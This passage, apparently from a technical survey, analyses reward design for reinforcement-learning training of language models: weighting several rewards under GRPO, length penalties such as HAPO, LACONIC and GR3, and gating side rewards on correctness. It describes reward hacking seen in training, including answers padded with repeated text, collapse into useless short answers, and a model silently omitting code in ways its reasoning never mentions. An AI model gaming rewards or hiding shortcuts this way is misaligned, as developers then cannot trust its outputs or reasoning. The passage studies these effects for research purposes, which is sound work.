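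Liu and colleagues conclude that a model tends to maximize the easier reward whatever its weight. To see why, suppose that writing more than 4,000 tokens raises the chance of a correct answer from p to q but forfeits a length reward with weight w. The longer answer has the higher expected total reward only if q − p is greater than w, which is impossible when w is 1. When w is 0.5, the extra reasoning must raise the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points, and few problems benefit that much. To make long reasoning worthwhile when it adds 10 points, the weight would have to be below 0.1. Lowering the weight also has no effect in groups that tie on correctness, because GRPO cancels it.

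### Weights that moved quality the wrong way

*Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) tested weights on a different task. Two language models read a description of a business process and wrote a diagram of it in a standard notation. Each valid diagram received three scores from 0 to 1: syntax (whether it follows the rules of the notation), readability (whether it is simple enough to understand) and content (whether it matches a reference diagram). The reward was the weighted sum of the three scores, or −1 if the software could not turn the output into a valid diagram. The scores were weighted either equally or with one counting three times as much as each of the others.

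These are the results on 105 test descriptions for models that had first learned from example diagrams. The quality scores are averages over the valid diagrams only.

| Model | Reward | Syntax | Readability | Content | Valid diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | before reinforcement learning | 0.824 | 0.794 | 0.561 | 36 |
| | equal weights | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 102 |
| | syntax × 3 | 0.662 | 0.884 | 0.551 | 82 |
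| | readability × 3 | 0.871 | 0.813 | 0.593 | 82 |
| | content × 3 | 0.801 | 0.822 | 0.564 | 38 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | before reinforcement learning | 0.869 | 0.807 | 0.595 | 78 |
| | equal weights | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.567 | 101 |
| | syntax × 3 | 0.881 | 0.930 | 0.585 | 99 |
| | readability × 3 | 0.812 | 0.946 | 0.592 | 102 |
| | content × 3 | 0.816 | 0.962 | 0.548 | 92 |

In Llama, tripling a score's weight always lowered that score compared with equal weights. In Qwen, extra weight on readability raised readability, but extra weight on content lowered content and raised readability instead.

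Rombach and colleagues offer two explanations. First, when one score dominates, it largely decides the ranking of the four answers in a group, and if the answers barely differ on that score, the ranking is mostly noise. Second, all three scores depend on the same diagram, so a change that raises one can lower the others. Rombach and colleagues also think readability is the easiest score to raise, because the model can always draw a simpler diagram.

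The table shows that the worst runs barely increased the reward they were trained on. With triple weight on content, and counting −1 for each invalid diagram, the Llama model's average reward works out to −0.43 before training and −0.40 after. The model trained with equal weights would have earned 0.68 under the same formula. The triple-weight model produced 38 valid diagrams after training, about as many as before. Its poor result therefore did not come from exploiting the heavier term.

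Chance may account for much of this. The team ran the equal-weight reward twice, using two separately written programs that compute the same number. When Llama started without the example diagrams, one run gave 39 valid diagrams and the other 88. From the same starting point, triple weight on content produced 93 valid diagrams and the highest syntax and content scores of all six rewards. The team recommends equal weights as the default, but the results better support the narrower conclusion that the weights did not reliably control quality.

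Removing the penalty for invalid diagrams unexpectedly increased repetition. When the team replaced the −1 with 0, Qwen drew almost the same simple structure for every description, and its syntax scores clustered at 0.750 with a standard deviation of only 0.002. Rombach and colleagues suggest that the penalty had preserved variety because different processes need different structures to be valid. But the repeated template was valid for 104 of the 105 descriptions, more than with the penalty, so the need for validity doesn't explain the variety well.

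### Five ways to penalize length

A developer can add a length penalty instead of changing an existing weight. In the formulas below, r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and L is the answer's length in tokens.

- **Fixed target.** L1, a method by Aggarwal and Welleck, asks for a length T in the prompt and charges for any distance from it: r − α|L − T|. A second version treats T as an upper bound.
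- **Soft limit.** DAPO, a variant of GRPO, charges nothing up to a length S. The charge then rises in a straight line to 1 at the maximum length M: r − (L − S)/(M − S) between S and M.
- **Position within the group.** Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model, was trained with a length score of s = 0.5 − (L − shortest)/(longest − shortest), where the shortest and longest answers come from the same group. A correct answer gets r + s. A wrong one gets s only if s is negative, and otherwise 0.
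- **Correct answers only.** Arora and Zanette use r × (1 − α σ(z)), where z is the number of standard deviations by which L exceeds the average length of the group's correct answers, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1.
- **Best earlier answer.** *HAPO* remembers h, the length of the shortest correct answer so far to the same problem. Its length score is cos(πL/2h), which is positive below h, zero at h, and −1 from 2h onward. Correct answers can lose at most 0.7. Wrong answers get no bonus for being shorter than h, and there is no length score until the model has solved the problem once.

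The table shows all five applied to the same four answers. The settings are T = 2,000 and α = 0.0003 for L1, S = 2,000 and M = 4,000 for DAPO, α = 0.4 for Arora and Zanette, and h = 2,000 for HAPO. Wrong answers start at 0 in every case, although DAPO itself starts them at −1.

| Penalty | Correct, 1,000 tokens | Correct, 3,000 tokens | Wrong, 1,000 tokens | Wrong, 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
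| Fixed target (L1) | 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.30 | −0.60 |
| Soft limit (DAPO) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Position in group (Kimi k1.5) | 1.50 | 0.83 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Correct only (Arora and Zanette) | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Best earlier answer (HAPO) | 1.71 | 0.30 | 0 | −1.00 |

All five rank both correct answers above both wrong ones here, but they treat wrong answers differently. With the fixed target, adding 1,000 tokens of filler to the short wrong answer can raise its score by 0.30. Yeo and colleagues' cosine reward creates the same kind of incentive, but here it stops at the target length. The fixed target can also rank a wrong answer above a correct one. With α = 0.0003, a correct answer more than about 3,333 tokens from the target scores lower than a wrong answer of exactly the target length.

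The soft limit doesn't penalize wrong answers shorter than S, so it mainly prevents truncation. Kimi's formula penalizes only answers in the longer half of the group's length range and gives short wrong answers no bonus. However, because the range depends on the group, the pressure to shorten never ends. If every answer has between 900 and 1,000 tokens, the longest still receives the full −0.5. HAPO also penalizes long wrong answers, but only on problems the model has solved before.

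Arora and Zanette's formula gives every wrong answer a reward of zero. When all the answers in a group are wrong, their rewards are equal, so the model isn't encouraged to make them longer or shorter. The disadvantage is that the formula penalizes an endless loop no more than a brief mistake.

### A repetition penalty that went too far

The HAPO team retrained several of these methods on the same 2,000 problems, starting from the 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The figures are averages over GSM8K, MATH500 and AIME 2024:

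| Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| none | 64.1% | 7,710 |
| correctness only | 66.0% | 5,674 |
| L1, exact target | 62.2% | 5,085 |
| L1, upper bound | 60.7% | 4,929 |
| Arora and Zanette | 62.5% | 4,856 |
| HAPO, length weight 1 | 62.2% | 3,937 |
| HAPO, length weight 0.5 | 59.6% | 4,085 |
| HAPO, length weight 0.1 | 59.0% | 3,934 |
| HAPO, length weight 1, with repetition penalty | 54.8% | 3,394 |

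Training on correctness alone made answers shorter and slightly more accurate. Every length penalty shortened them further but lowered accuracy by three to seven points compared with that run.

Reducing HAPO's length weight from 1 to 0.1 did not restore accuracy. *HAPO* suggests that GRPO's normalisation partly cancels the weight. With the published settings, it should cancel it almost completely, because each group had only two answers and GRPO gives the better of two answers the same advantage however small the difference in reward. HAPO's formula always ranks correct answers above wrong ones and ranks equally correct answers only by length, so any weight from just above 0 up to 1 produces the same ranking and the same advantages. If so, the three runs differed only by chance, and repeated runs can vary by 4.5 points on GSM8K, 3.7 on MATH500 and 2.1 on AIME.

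The team then subtracted a repetition penalty, equal to the share of an answer's tokens that belong to repeated three-token sequences. Answers became shorter on all three benchmarks, but accuracy fell from 79.1% to 73.6% on GSM8K, from 81.1% to 73.1% on MATH500, and from 26.6% to 17.7% on AIME. The drop on GSM8K is not much larger than the variation between the three runs above, but the drops of eight and nine points on the harder benchmarks are too large to dismiss as such variation.

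The team suspects that the penalty was too strong and suggests measuring repetition over longer runs of tokens and lowering the penalty's weight. The formula supports this. Without the penalty, a correct answer scores at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and a wrong answer scores at most 0. The repetition penalty can subtract up to 1, so a long correct answer can score below a short wrong one if its share of repeated tokens is more than 0.3 higher. Correct algebra also repeats short expressions, so the penalty is most likely to hurt the long solutions that hard problems need.

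The memory of past answers can also make the length penalty too strong. When the team set h to the average length of earlier correct answers instead of the shortest, average accuracy fell to 55.9%. One likely reason is that the penalty on correct answers is capped. Correct answers longer than about 1.5h all lose the same 0.7, so training doesn't favor the shorter ones among them. With a higher h, fewer answers exceed that length, so there is more pressure to shorten.

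### Side effects outside mathematics

A length penalty can look harmless on the training problems and still change behavior elsewhere. In early 2026, two researchers spent about two weeks looking for such changes. They trained Qwen3-4B on 2,400 mathematics problems with Arora and Zanette's penalty, using a variant of GRPO with eight answers per problem and no division by the group's standard deviation. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model for some of the tests. Their most compressed model used about 15% as many tokens as the original Qwen3-4B, and a rough check on AIME 2025 showed no loss of accuracy.

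The trained model took more shortcuts. When asked to count the spelling errors in a text of about 2,500 tokens with one spelling error, the original model was right 94% of the time and the trained model 84%. The original model checked each word in turn. In half of its wrong answers, the trained model judged whole paragraphs at a time instead. It returned to checking each word when the prompt told it to work step by step.

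In a programming test, the model had to move one function out of a class and return the whole program. A more strongly compressed version often stopped copying the class at the point where the function had been, so it left out code that needed no changes. When the researchers rearranged the class so that later code did need a change, the model included it. Its written reasoning did not mention the decision to leave code out.

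Some side effects were neutral or welcome. When a hint in the prompt changed its answer, the model was more likely than before to acknowledge in its reasoning that it had relied on the hint. It refused fraudulent or deceptive requests more tersely. In 100 ordinary conversations, a judge found no clear change in invented facts, tone, or confused and repetitive answers. The researchers concluded that none of the side effects was critical.

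That is a reasonable reading for small models and moderate compression, though the spelling test shows a loss that did not appear in the mathematics scores. The design of the penalty may also matter, because this one rewarded brevity only in correct answers, unlike the per-token penalty that made Lamparth and colleagues' model less accurate.

### Letting the training set the weight

A developer usually knows how long answers should be, but not which penalty weight will produce that length. Constrained methods let the developer set a length limit directly. The software then raises the weight while answers exceed the limit and lowers it while they stay within it. This adjustable weight is called a Lagrange multiplier.

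Moskovitz and colleagues applied this idea to several reward terms in 2023. They looked for each term's proxy point, the score beyond which further gains no longer mean better answers, and adjusted the weights during training so that no term went past it. They used a smooth function to keep the multipliers between −1 and 1. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) found that this function made the multipliers change too slowly, so that a weight stayed high long after the model had met the limit. It cut the values off at −1 and 1 instead.

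Constraints can also express goals that a fixed weighted sum of rewards cannot. *L3Ms* (2024) required answers to stay between a minimum and a maximum length. One reward favors longer answers and the other favors shorter ones, so with equal weights they add up to zero for every answer. With a constraint on each reward, average lengths stayed within the required range.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, use a single constraint, an average budget of B tokens. An answer's cost c is zero up to the budget and (L − B)/B above it, and its reward is r − λc. After each batch, the software updates the multiplier:

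λ ← λ + η × (average length / B − 1), kept between 0 and a ceiling

Suppose the budget is 2,000 tokens, λ is 0.20 and the step size η is 0.1.

1. The first batch averages 3,000 tokens, 50% over budget. λ rises by 0.1 × 0.5 to 0.25, and the reward for a correct answer of 4,000 tokens falls from 0.80 to 0.75.
2. The second batch averages 1,600 tokens, 20% under budget. λ falls by 0.1 × 0.2 to 0.23, and the same answer now earns 0.77.

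The step sizes in the paper are much smaller, from 0.001 to 0.01, so λ changes gradually. If the average length stays under budget, λ eventually reaches zero and only correctness counts. The ceiling on λ is B/(M − B), where M is the maximum length, which keeps a long correct answer from scoring below a short wrong one.

The length penalty has to stop at zero once an answer is within the token budget. When the team let the penalty go negative for shorter answers, the model received more reward for every token it saved, and early in training its answers shrank to extremely short, useless text.

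The next table gives results for DeepScaleR, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. All training runs had a maximum length of about 4,000 tokens, while the tests allowed 32,000. The averages cover four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Average accuracy | Average tokens | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 51.1% | 5,176 | 38.8% |
| correctness only | 48.4% | 3,484 | 29.6% |
| budget of 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 | 34.8% |
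| budget of 1,500 | 48.3% | 2,119 | 29.6% |
| budget of 1,000 | 47.1% | 1,643 | 28.1% |

With a budget of 2,000, the model used less than half as many tokens, and its accuracy fell by less than one point on average, though by four points on AIME. It also did better than the model trained on correctness alone, possibly because fewer of its answers reached the maximum length during training. Tighter budgets lowered accuracy further, so the developer still has to choose how much accuracy to give up, but a budget in tokens is easier to choose than a weight.

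Two weaknesses follow from the formulas. First, GRPO cancels λ, like any other weight, in groups where only the cost varies, so every λ above zero has the same effect there. Second, the constraint applies to the average. If 95 answers have 1,500 tokens each and five loop until they reach 4,000, the average is 1,625. With a budget of 2,000, λ then falls toward zero, which removes the penalty on the loops.

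### Matching the scores of good examples

Another way to avoid choosing a weight is to stop maximizing the terms. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, collect a good example answer for each prompt, score it with the same reward, and train the model to reach the same score:

R = −(score of the model's answer − score of the example)²

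RCfD scores an answer by how close its reward is to that of an example answer. If the example scores 4, an answer that scores 5 gets −1, the same as an answer that scores 3. Scoring higher than the example brings no benefit, so training gives the model no incentive to exploit the reward further. When there are several reward terms, RCfD compares the answer's score with the example's on each term separately, puts the results on a common scale and adds them.

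The team tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, with summaries that people had preferred as examples:

| Training | Reward-model score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| preferred summaries (the examples) | 4.14 | 40 |
| none | 0.45 | 115 |
| reward model, no KL penalty | 5.64 | 95 |
| reward model, tuned KL penalty | 3.92 | 136 |
| RCfD, reward model only | 4.17 | 138 |
| reward model and length, tuned weight | 4.68 | 50 |
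| RCfD, reward model and length | 4.23 | 39 |

With both terms, RCfD came close to the examples on each without a search for the right weight. A plain sum of the terms also came fairly close, but only after the team tried many weights and settled on 0.005. Because RCfD restrains only what its terms measure, using it with the reward model alone matched the examples' score but produced summaries more than three times as long.

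It also needs a suitable example for every training prompt, and it discourages the model from scoring higher than the examples even when a higher score would reflect a better response. For repetition, such a target could have an advantage over HAPO's penalty, because good solutions contain some repeated phrases and the model could repeat as much as they do without being penalized. Rita and colleagues did not test this.

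### What a KL penalty can prevent

Developers often respond to strange outputs by raising the KL penalty, which works well against text that the reference model would hardly ever write. When Rita and colleagues trained a model to write positive film reviews without a KL penalty, it received almost the highest possible reward for text that a judge rated as completely unnatural. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the reviews were both positive and fairly natural. But the right weight was hard to find, and small changes to it altered the model's behavior considerably.

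A KL penalty cannot correct a tendency that the reference model already has, because it does not penalize keeping that tendency. In the summarization experiment, the untrained model's summaries averaged 115 tokens, while the examples had 40. With a tuned penalty, the summaries still grew to 136 tokens.

A KL penalty is also weak against loops, because a language model assigns high probability to repeated text. In another experiment, Rita and colleagues rewarded a model for writing text to which its frozen original assigned high probability. It produced unnatural, repetitive sentences with an average log-probability of −0.19 per token under the original model, which corresponds to a probability of about 83%. Even if the trained model had given every token a probability of 1, a KL penalty with weight β would have averaged only 0.19β per token. This supports the earlier explanation of why Yeo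 and colleagues' model padded its answers with repeated text despite a KL penalty.

A single overused word also adds little to the penalty. If a model becomes 2.75 times as likely to write "goblin" at some point in an answer (a 175% increase), the penalty for that word is about β, applied once. A penalty large enough to prevent this would also hold back useful changes of the same size.

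## Making side rewards depend on success at the task

When rewards are simply added together, a wrong answer can still receive auxiliary points, even with lower weights or extra penalties. A gated reward prevents this by counting the auxiliary terms only to the extent that the answer earns the task reward.

### Paying for style only when the answer is correct

The simplest gate is a yes-or-no condition. In the example of four answers, suppose the style score counts only if the answer is correct:

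| Answer | Plain sum | Gated reward | Advantage, plain sum | Advantage, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, short | 3 | 3 | −1.21 | +0.17 |
| B: correct, long | 7 | 7 | +0.73 | +1.57 |
| C: wrong, short | 4 | 0 | −0.73 | −0.87 |
| D: wrong, long, repetitive | 8 | 0 | +1.21 | −0.87 |

D drops from first place to joint last, and A's advantage becomes positive. But B's advantage is still nine times A's, because the judge gives longer text higher scores and the condition doesn't change that. Whether A's advantage stays positive also depends on the other answers. If C were another long correct answer, the rewards would be 3, 7, 7 and 0, with a mean of 4.25, and training would discourage A again.

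Liu and colleagues tested such a condition in their mathematics experiments with GDPO. An answer earned the length point only if it was correct and had no more than 4,000 tokens. For DeepSeek-R1-7B, the table gives accuracy, with the share of answers over 4,000 tokens in parentheses:

| Benchmark | Before | GRPO, plain | GRPO, gated | GDPO, plain | GDPO, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.3% (29.2%) | 53.1% (0.2%) | 57.7% (12.3%) |
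| AMC | 82.9% (57.2%) | 83.8% (0.6%) | 82.9% (8.6%) | 84.0% (0.3%) | 85.9% (3.8%) |
| MATH | 93.6% (26.0%) | 94.1% (0.5%) | 93.2% (2.7%) | 93.9% (0.1%) | 93.9% (1.4%) |
| Minerva | 49.8% (41.8%) | 53.2% (0.2%) | 53.2% (2.5%) | 53.8% (0.1%) | 53.4% (1.0%) |
| Olympiad | 58.2% (60.6%) | 60.2% (1.1%) | 59.1% (10.3%) | 59.7% (0.4%) | 60.8% (6.2%) |

With GDPO, the condition raised AIME accuracy by 4.6 points, to above its level before training, but more answers exceeded the length limit. Lowering the length weight to 0.25 had given an AIME accuracy of only 54.7%. The condition was much less useful with ordinary GRPO. It lowered accuracy on three of the five benchmarks, and AIME accuracy was 53.3%, the same as with a length weight of 0.25, which had produced far fewer long answers.

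The extra length appeared mostly on hard problems, as the formula for the expected reward would suggest. With a plain sum, as calculated earlier, longer reasoning increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of success, from p to q, by more than the length weight w. When the length reward depends on success, a short answer gets p(1 + w) on average and a long one gets q, so longer reasoning is better rewarded if q/p is greater than 1 + w. At a weight of 1, it must more than double the chance of success, so an increase from 10% to 30% is enough but one from 60% to 80% is not.

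The same formula helps explain why the weight became easier to use. At a weight of 0.25, longer reasoning has to raise the chance of success by only a quarter. When Liu and colleagues lowered the weight of the gated term from 1 to 0.25, the share of long answers rose steadily, whereas changing the weight of the ungated term had produced no consistent pattern.

One auxiliary reward in the programming experiment, a point for code that runs without errors, did not depend on success at the task. Adding it under GDPO lowered the share of programs that produced errors on all four benchmarks, for example from 13.2% to 2.5% on CodeContests. It also lowered the share of test cases passed by 0.2 to 3.3 percentage points. A program can run without errors and still do the wrong thing, so this reward probably competed with the task reward to some extent.

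### Leaving the length of wrong answers alone

A length penalty can apply to correct answers only, or to wrong ones as well. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared the two by training Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with GRPO for 1,200 steps. Correct answers earned a bonus of up to 0.3 for brevity. A second coefficient, β, set how much length counted for wrong answers.

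| Training | MATH-500 accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| none | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| β = 0, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| β = 0, second run | 59.6% | 591 |
| β = 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 |
| β = 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 |
| β = 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

Every run with β above zero collapsed into very short answers, but so did one of the two runs with β at zero. The run with β = 0.01 followed almost the same course as the collapsed run with β at zero, so we can learn little about wrong answers from this comparison alone. The wider comparison is stronger evidence, because all eight setups in which a wrong answer's reward varied continuously with its length collapsed, compared with one of the six that rewarded brevity only in correct answers or used a yes-or-no threshold.

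Lee and colleagues blame GRPO's normalisation, which enlarges even a tiny length penalty when every answer in a group is wrong. They say the resulting advantages grow without limit, but no advantage in a group of 16 can exceed about 3.9. Instead, the penalty's effect stays at full strength however similar the lengths become. Their published formula for β also has the wrong sign for this explanation, because it gives longer wrong answers a higher reward. A separate run with an ordinary penalty on all long answers, which has the right sign, collapsed to 68.0% accuracy and 561 tokens.

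Their own method, ACOER, gives a brevity bonus only to correct answers. It measures length against a moving average of recent correct answers. The bonus weight grows by 2% at a time while accuracy holds and shrinks by 5% when accuracy has fallen by two points or more. The trained model scored 88.4% on MATH-500 with 2,134 tokens. Shortening the answers still reduced accuracy on the hardest fifth of the difficulty scale, from 78.4% to 74.6%. The second run with β at zero shows that a gate alone does not prevent collapse, and results from one small model are not enough to show that ACOER does.

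### A gate that opens gradually

A yes-or-no condition needs a clear line between success and failure. Verma's search agent had a graded task reward instead, F1, the overlap between the model's answer and the reference. After the plain sum of five terms had failed, he multiplied the four side terms by a gate that depends on F1:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (sum of the side terms)

σ again maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the formula has no settings to tune.

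| F1 | Gate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.052 |
| 0.3 | 0.172 |
| 0.5 | 0.311 |
| 0.7 | 0.468 |
| 1 | 0.731 |

Since σ(F1) only ranges from 0.5 to 0.73, the gate is close to multiplying by F1. Verma gives two reasons for preferring it to a hard condition. The better one is that a nearly correct answer still earns something for good search behavior, which gives the model some guidance toward a correct one. The other is that the gate keeps the reward differentiable, which should not matter here because GRPO uses only the reward's value, not its slope.

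The gate applies to the deductions too. A completely wrong answer pays nothing for needless searches or malformed commands.

Verma then changed one part of the design at a time:

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| F1 alone | collapsed, with many needless searches |
| plain sum | survived, but declined and did worse than the gated reward |
| gate that does not change with F1 | worst of the four |
| gated reward without Clip-Cov | survived, but results fluctuated and multi-step questions got worse |

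Clip-Cov is a change to the update meant to keep the model's choices varied. The gate in the third row does not depend on F1, so it amounts to a plain sum with different weights, yet Verma ranks it below the plain sum. Some of these differences may therefore be due to the weights or to chance.

He gives no scores for the four versions, and his best agent's score is uncertain. It averaged 30.8% in one evaluation and 23.1% in another, each with 500 questions per dataset, and he has not found out why they differ. The ablations suggest that the gate improves on the plain sum, but not by how much.

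### When almost no answer succeeds

Verma warns that the gate fails if F1 is close to zero for nearly every answer, because the side terms then have almost no effect and the model again has nothing to learn from. He suggests training on example answers first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier problems.

In the earlier example of a model that solves 2% of its problems, about 85% of groups of eight have no correct answer, so a yes-or-no condition makes every reward in those groups zero. Most of the remaining groups have exactly one correct answer. Its auxiliary score has no effect under GRPO, because a single nonzero reward among eight produces the same advantages whatever its size. The auxiliary terms can influence the update only when at least two answers are correct, which happens in about 1% of groups, compared with 96% at a success rate of 50%.

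A gate is therefore a poor way to teach something the model needs before it can succeed at all, such as an answer format the software can read. A simple format reward usually does no harm when it is just added to the other rewards, so there is less reason to gate it.

### Multiplying the reward by a length factor

GR3, short for Group Relative Reward Rescaling, is the method that Li, Lou and colleagues proposed in their paper on length inflation, which they presented at the 2026 ICML conference. It multiplies the task reward R by a factor that shrinks with length:

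R × S, where S = 1 / (1 + α × length / mean length of the group)

With α = 0.33, the setting used for mathematics and code, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward, one half as long keeps 86%, and one twice as long keeps 60%. The average is taken over the group, so an answer of a given length loses less reward on hard problems that need long answers.

Two propositions in the paper compare this with adding a length score. Let μ stand for a group mean. If the reward is R + λS, an answer's deviation from the group mean is

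(R − μ_R) + λ(S − μ_S)

The second part, which depends on length, has the same weight λ for every answer, however good or bad.

For the product, write S as μ_S + (S − μ_S) and R as μ_R + (R − μ_R). Then RS equals μ_Rμ_S + μ_S(R − μ_R) + R(S − μ_S). The mean of RS is μ_Rμ_S + Cov(R, S). Subtracting it leaves

R(S − μ_S) + μ_S(R − μ_R) − Cov(R, S)

The length part is now multiplied by R, so it applies fully to a correct answer (R = 1) and is zero for a wrong one (R = 0). Dividing by the standard deviation then gives the advantage.

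To see the difference, suppose the short answers in the four-answer example have 1,000 tokens and the long ones 3,000, correctness is the only task reward, α is 1/3 and λ is 1:

| Answer | S | R + S | Deviation | R × S | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, short | 0.86 | 1.86 | +0.60 | 0.86 | +0.48 |
| B: correct, long | 0.67 | 1.67 | +0.40 | 0.67 | +0.29 |
| C: wrong, short | 0.86 | 0.86 | −0.40 | 0 | −0.38 |
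| D: wrong, long | 0.67 | 0.67 | −0.60 | 0 | −0.38 |

With addition, C scores higher than D only because it is shorter. If all four answers were wrong, their ranking would depend only on length. With multiplication, all four would get zero.

For a reward of 0 or 1, multiplying is the same as applying a penalty only to correct answers. The two methods differ when the reward is graded, as with a reward model. In that setting, Li and colleagues also tried applying the length penalty only above a threshold score. Every threshold they tested gave a lower task reward than ordinary GRPO and made answers too short.

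Multiplication does not cancel a judge's preference for long text either. With the gated style scores, A receives a reward of 3 and B receives 7. A would score higher than B only if α exceeded 4, about twelve times the value Li and colleagues used for mathematics.

### GR3 compared with other ways to limit length

Li and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with several methods. These are the results after 800 steps:

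| Training | AIME 2024 | Tokens | MATH500 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.0% | 12,885 | 87.2% | 5,788 |
| cap of about 4,000 tokens | 32.5% | 3,419 | 86.5% | 1,438 |
| cap of about 8,000 tokens | 34.8% | 6,684 | 87.6% | 2,918 |
| Arora and Zanette, weight 0.01 | 41.4% | 9,544 | 76.0% | 1,349 |
| Arora and Zanette, weight 0.2 | 41.3% | 10,412 | 60.5% | 1,265 |
| GR3 | 44.0% | 8,760 | 88.7% | 2,405 |

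GR3 was the most accurate on both benchmarks and used far fewer tokens than GRPO. The caps saved more tokens but lost accuracy on the hard problems. Arora and Zanette's penalty made answers to easy problems too short. It measures length in standard deviations, so when the answers to an easy problem all have similar lengths, a few extra tokens count as a large deviation. In one published example, the model reduced its reasoning to a single faulty line. GR3 instead divides by the mean length, which does not shrink toward zero when the answers have similar lengths.

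Kimi k1.5's length penalty is missing from the table because training with it collapsed. Li and colleagues attribute the collapse to the penalty's additive form, which penalizes long wrong answers as well as long correct ones. The results of Lee and colleagues fit this explanation, but Kimi's developers trained a working model with the penalty, so other settings must matter too.

The 7-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern:

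| Benchmark | Before | GRPO | GR3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.4% (13,213 tokens) | 57.1% (11,079) | 60.1% (7,923) |
| AIME 2025 | 39.4% (14,032) | 44.7% (12,540) | 46.9% (8,582) |
| AMC 2023 | 89.8% (6,385) | 90.3% (7,256) | 93.0% (3,090) |
| MATH500 | 92.1% (3,994) | 92.1% (5,006) | 94.0% (1,764) |

With this model, GR3 used 32% and 56% fewer tokens than GRPO on two programming benchmarks and scored slightly lower. Li and colleagues explain the gains in mathematics by arguing that a larger share of the tokens in a shorter answer contributes to the result, so the reward reinforces useful steps more than filler.

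Accuracy depends on the strength of the penalty, α. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 34.9% on AIME 2024 with α = 1, compared with 45.2% at 0.33 and 43.2% at 0.1. To choose α, the team runs a short trial and considers a hypothetical answer of average length with the highest task reward in its group. They pick the largest α that would give this answer a non-negative advantage in at least 99.9% of groups.

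### Negative rewards and the position of zero

Multiplication has the opposite effect when the task reward is negative. Suppose two bad answers both score −2. With the factors from the example above, the short one gets −2 × 0.86 = −1.71 and the long one gets −2 × 0.67 = −1.33, so the longer answer has the higher reward.

GR3 avoids this by converting reward-model scores before multiplying. It subtracts the score of a reference answer and applies a sigmoid, which keeps every result between 0 and 1. A very bad answer scores near zero, so its length hardly affects the final reward.

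A designer who multiplies rewards has to set the task reward to zero wherever an answer deserves no credit for brevity. Adding a constant to make all rewards positive doesn't achieve this. The constant has no effect in ordinary GRPO, which subtracts the group mean, but it changes which answers earn more when rewards are multiplied. If a wrong answer scores 1 and a correct one 2, instead of 0 and 1, short wrong answers again earn more than long wrong ones. The tool-calling reward that ranged from −3 to 3 and the deduction of 1 for invalid diagrams would both need their zero points reset before being multiplied.

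With the converted scores, GR3 worked well in chat. Answers by Qwen3-8B to Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens under GRPO but only to 1,178 under GR3. The score rose from 77.2 to 90.6 under GRPO and to 92.8 under GR3. The team used an α of only 0.00133, so an answer twice as long as average lost just over 0.1% of its reward compared with one of average length. This small penalty was enough to stop the growth, which suggests that many answers in a group had nearly equal scores, which the normalisation again spread apart.

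### When most answers are correct

A gate withholds the side rewards only from wrong answers, so those rewards still determine the update in groups where every answer is correct. Li and colleagues prove that, however small α is, some correct answer in such a group must get a negative advantage unless all the answers have the same length. The advantages add up to zero, so the longest answer always gets a negative one. GR3 leaves these groups out of training.

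*SmartThinker* (2026) adjusts the length weight for each group instead, so that no correct answer gets a negative advantage. Correct answers have length scores of zero or less, and wrong ones have zero. The weight can then be at most

share of wrong answers / (mean length score − lowest length score)

Suppose a quarter of the answers are wrong, the mean length score is −0.2 and the lowest is −0.7. The limit is then 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5. The limit approaches zero as the share of wrong answers approaches zero, unless all the length scores are equal.

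*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a related effect in groups with few correct answers. Wrong answers have no length penalty, so they lower the group's average penalty. If two of eight answers are correct and average 4,000 tokens, GRPO in effect compares each one's length with 1,000 tokens. This reduces the correct answers' lead over the wrong ones, but does not change the difference between the two correct answers. The paper proposes comparing lengths only among the correct answers.

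CONCUR, the method of Leng and colleagues, extends the gate to every pair of answers. Within each group, it replaces the normalized auxiliary scores with the closest scores that meet two conditions. An answer with a higher task reward can't have a lower auxiliary score, and all answers with the maximum task reward must have the same auxiliary score. In the gated four-answer example, the normalized style scores are 0 for A, 1.63 for B and −0.82 for C and D. CONCUR gives A and B their average, 0.82, and leaves C and D unchanged. After adding normalized correctness, both correct answers have +1.82 and both wrong answers have −1.82, so B's extra length no longer helps it.

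Leng and colleagues compared CONCUR with GDPO on a mixture of tasks, using the same gated rewards. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the default version raised the average mathematics score from 41.3 to 48.8 and the writing score from 62.3 to 68.6. Two other models also improved by more than four points on average over all 15 benchmarks. The second condition mainly helped mathematics, while the first mainly helped writing, where more than half of the auxiliary signal had come to oppose the task reward.

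However, CONCUR controlled length less well, and correct mathematics answers earned lower length scores by the end of training. CONCUR also relies on the task reward being accurate. The writing rewards came from a judge that also scored the writing benchmarks, and the gains over GDPO were smaller with a second judge.

### Letting quality set the direction of the update

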